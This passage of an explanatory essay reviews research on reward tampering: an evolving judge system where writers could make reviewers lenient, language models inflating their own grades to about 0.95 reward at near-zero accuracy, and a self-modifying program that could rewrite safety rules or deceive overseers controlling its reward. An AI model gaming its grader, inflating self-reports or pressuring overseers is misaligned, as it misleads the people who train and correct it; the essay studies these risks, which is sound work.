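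*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that evolves both the agents that write papers, proofs or code and the agents that judge their work. The system freezes one judge for a period called an epoch and meanwhile tests possible replacements on a separate set of cases with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. A new judge takes over only if it does better on these cases than the current one, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old judge.

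This resembles Schmidhuber's answer to the bogus utility function, since the replacement must pass a standard already in force. A judge can't win promotion by scoring the writers generously if the writers can't influence the known answers. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75% for a search without an evolving judge.

The paper also shows how much a score can depend on the reviewer. One reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this leniency, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, slightly less often than the lenient one. The lenient reviewer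 accepted 86% of the papers by their best writing agent, the corrected reviewer accepted 31%, and a reviewer from an earlier project accepted 5%.

A writer that benefits from a lenient reviewer is not tampering, because the reviewer's verdict reaches the system unaltered. But the writer would also benefit from making the reviewer more lenient. The two share a workspace in this system, and 83% of the code changes accepted in the DeepSWE run affected parts used by both the coder and the reviewer. Freezing the judge keeps those changes from affecting the scores until a new judge passes the test on known answers.

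### Models that set their own reward

The simplest way to give an agent control of its reward is to let it choose the reward's value. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove under what conditions this control earns an agent more reward than doing the task honestly, then train language models under those conditions.

Their proof concerns an agent whose reward is between 0 and 1 and depends only on what it observes. They make three assumptions about an action $a_w$ that manipulates the observation. It always gives the maximum reward of 1, it is available in every state, and no honest action gives more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that takes an honest action $a$ first, and manipulates from then on, earns at most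 $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference in value is therefore

$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

If honest work is worth at most 0.6 a step, the difference is at least 0.4, the same amount a Gödel machine lost by waiting one step to use a reliable delusion box. A language model that sets its reward by writing down a grade meets the assumptions almost perfectly, but the spliced cable doesn't, because it takes 20 steps to set up and can fail.

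Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. Grade inflation here means the average grade a model gives itself minus its actual accuracy.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
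|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | The true score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set its reward on the summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The training method explains why accuracy suffered. After each answer, it makes the text the model just produced more likely if the reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below. When the reward is the model's own grade, a high grade makes the model more likely to produce both that grade and the summary that came before it, regardless of the summary's quality.

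Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. But part of the difference may be due to limited room for inflation, since a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.2, even if it always gives itself full marks. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

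Separating the grades from the reward reduced inflation to around zero or below on arithmetic and film reviews, and to 0.55 on summaries. More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore remained. Africa and Ting attribute this remainder to overconfidence. The scoring may also contribute. They measured summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score.

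### A habit of giving high grades

These results match what the proof predicts for an agent that maximises reward, but they don't show that the models were such agents. As in the objection to Cohen's argument, training can strengthen behaviour that led to reward without producing an agent whose goal is reward. The training method doesn't require the model to predict reward or have it as a goal. Llama may simply have learned to write a high number after every summary.

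Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the trained model that low grades would earn the reward from now on. A model that understood this and was pursuing reward would switch to low grades at once, while one that had only acquired a habit would keep giving high grades until further training changed it. Africa and Ting did not run such a test.

The objection is sound, but it gives little reassurance about systems that people train or select by score. The process that shaped the agents favoured whatever raised the score, so it could have produced both Llama's high grades and the missing markers even if no agent wanted reward.

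An explicit reward maximiser differs from these systems in ways that the experiments could not test. Training can strengthen a form of tampering only after the model has tried it, whereas the Gödel machine in the worked proof works out that splicing the cable will increase its reward before it has ever done so. The effect of separating grades from reward may not carry over either. A trained model may stop inflating its grades once they no longer bring reward, but a reward maximiser that stopped for the same reason would then look for another way to reach its reward channel.

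Africa and Ting raise a related worry that more capable models might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them, even if the grades have no effect on reward. The behavior of two small models choosing a number is weak evidence about either case.

### A read-only utility function

Designers could fix the agent's goal by writing it into the program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's paper on introspection in language models describes such a program and extends Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee to it.

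The construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure $f$ that turns every program into a program, the theorem guarantees a program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$, the program that $f$ produces from $e$'s code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an $f$ that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs a modified version of the code. The resulting program can therefore examine and improve itself.

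They then make the evaluator accept a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of inequality (2), and they supply the axioms and the utility function as read-only data. They prove that this program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function. Every rewrite it makes is therefore globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, if the axioms are consistent. His argument depends only on the existence of a proof of (2), so it doesn't matter which program found the proof.

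The guarantee applies to programs that fit this definition. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang leave open whether it could apply to today's language models, which they say have not been shown to have complete access to their own workings. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not fit the definition, because its agents cannot modify the language model and because it accepts changes without proof.

If the utility function is read-only, the program can't replace it, but the function still adds up the reward that arrives from outside. The rewrite that splices the cable leaves the function unchanged and still satisfies inequality (2), so the evaluator accepts it, and it qualifies as globally optimal under the transferred theorem.

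Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that such a program could eventually rewrite any safety rule in its own source code, because some sequence of working programs leads to any possible code. Their proof uses an evaluator that doesn't block any change, so it doesn't show that the program would choose to do this. A program that requires a proof of (2) would remove a safety rule only if doing so raised its utility. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that designers must enforce such rules from somewhere the program cannot write to, and they recommend that humans oversee the program and be able to veto its self-modifications.

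This is good advice for protecting rules the program might otherwise edit, but it doesn't protect the reward channel, which a program can influence without writing to it. If human overseers decide a machine's reward, they are part of that channel, and a machine that maximises equation (1) has a reason to deceive or pressure them.
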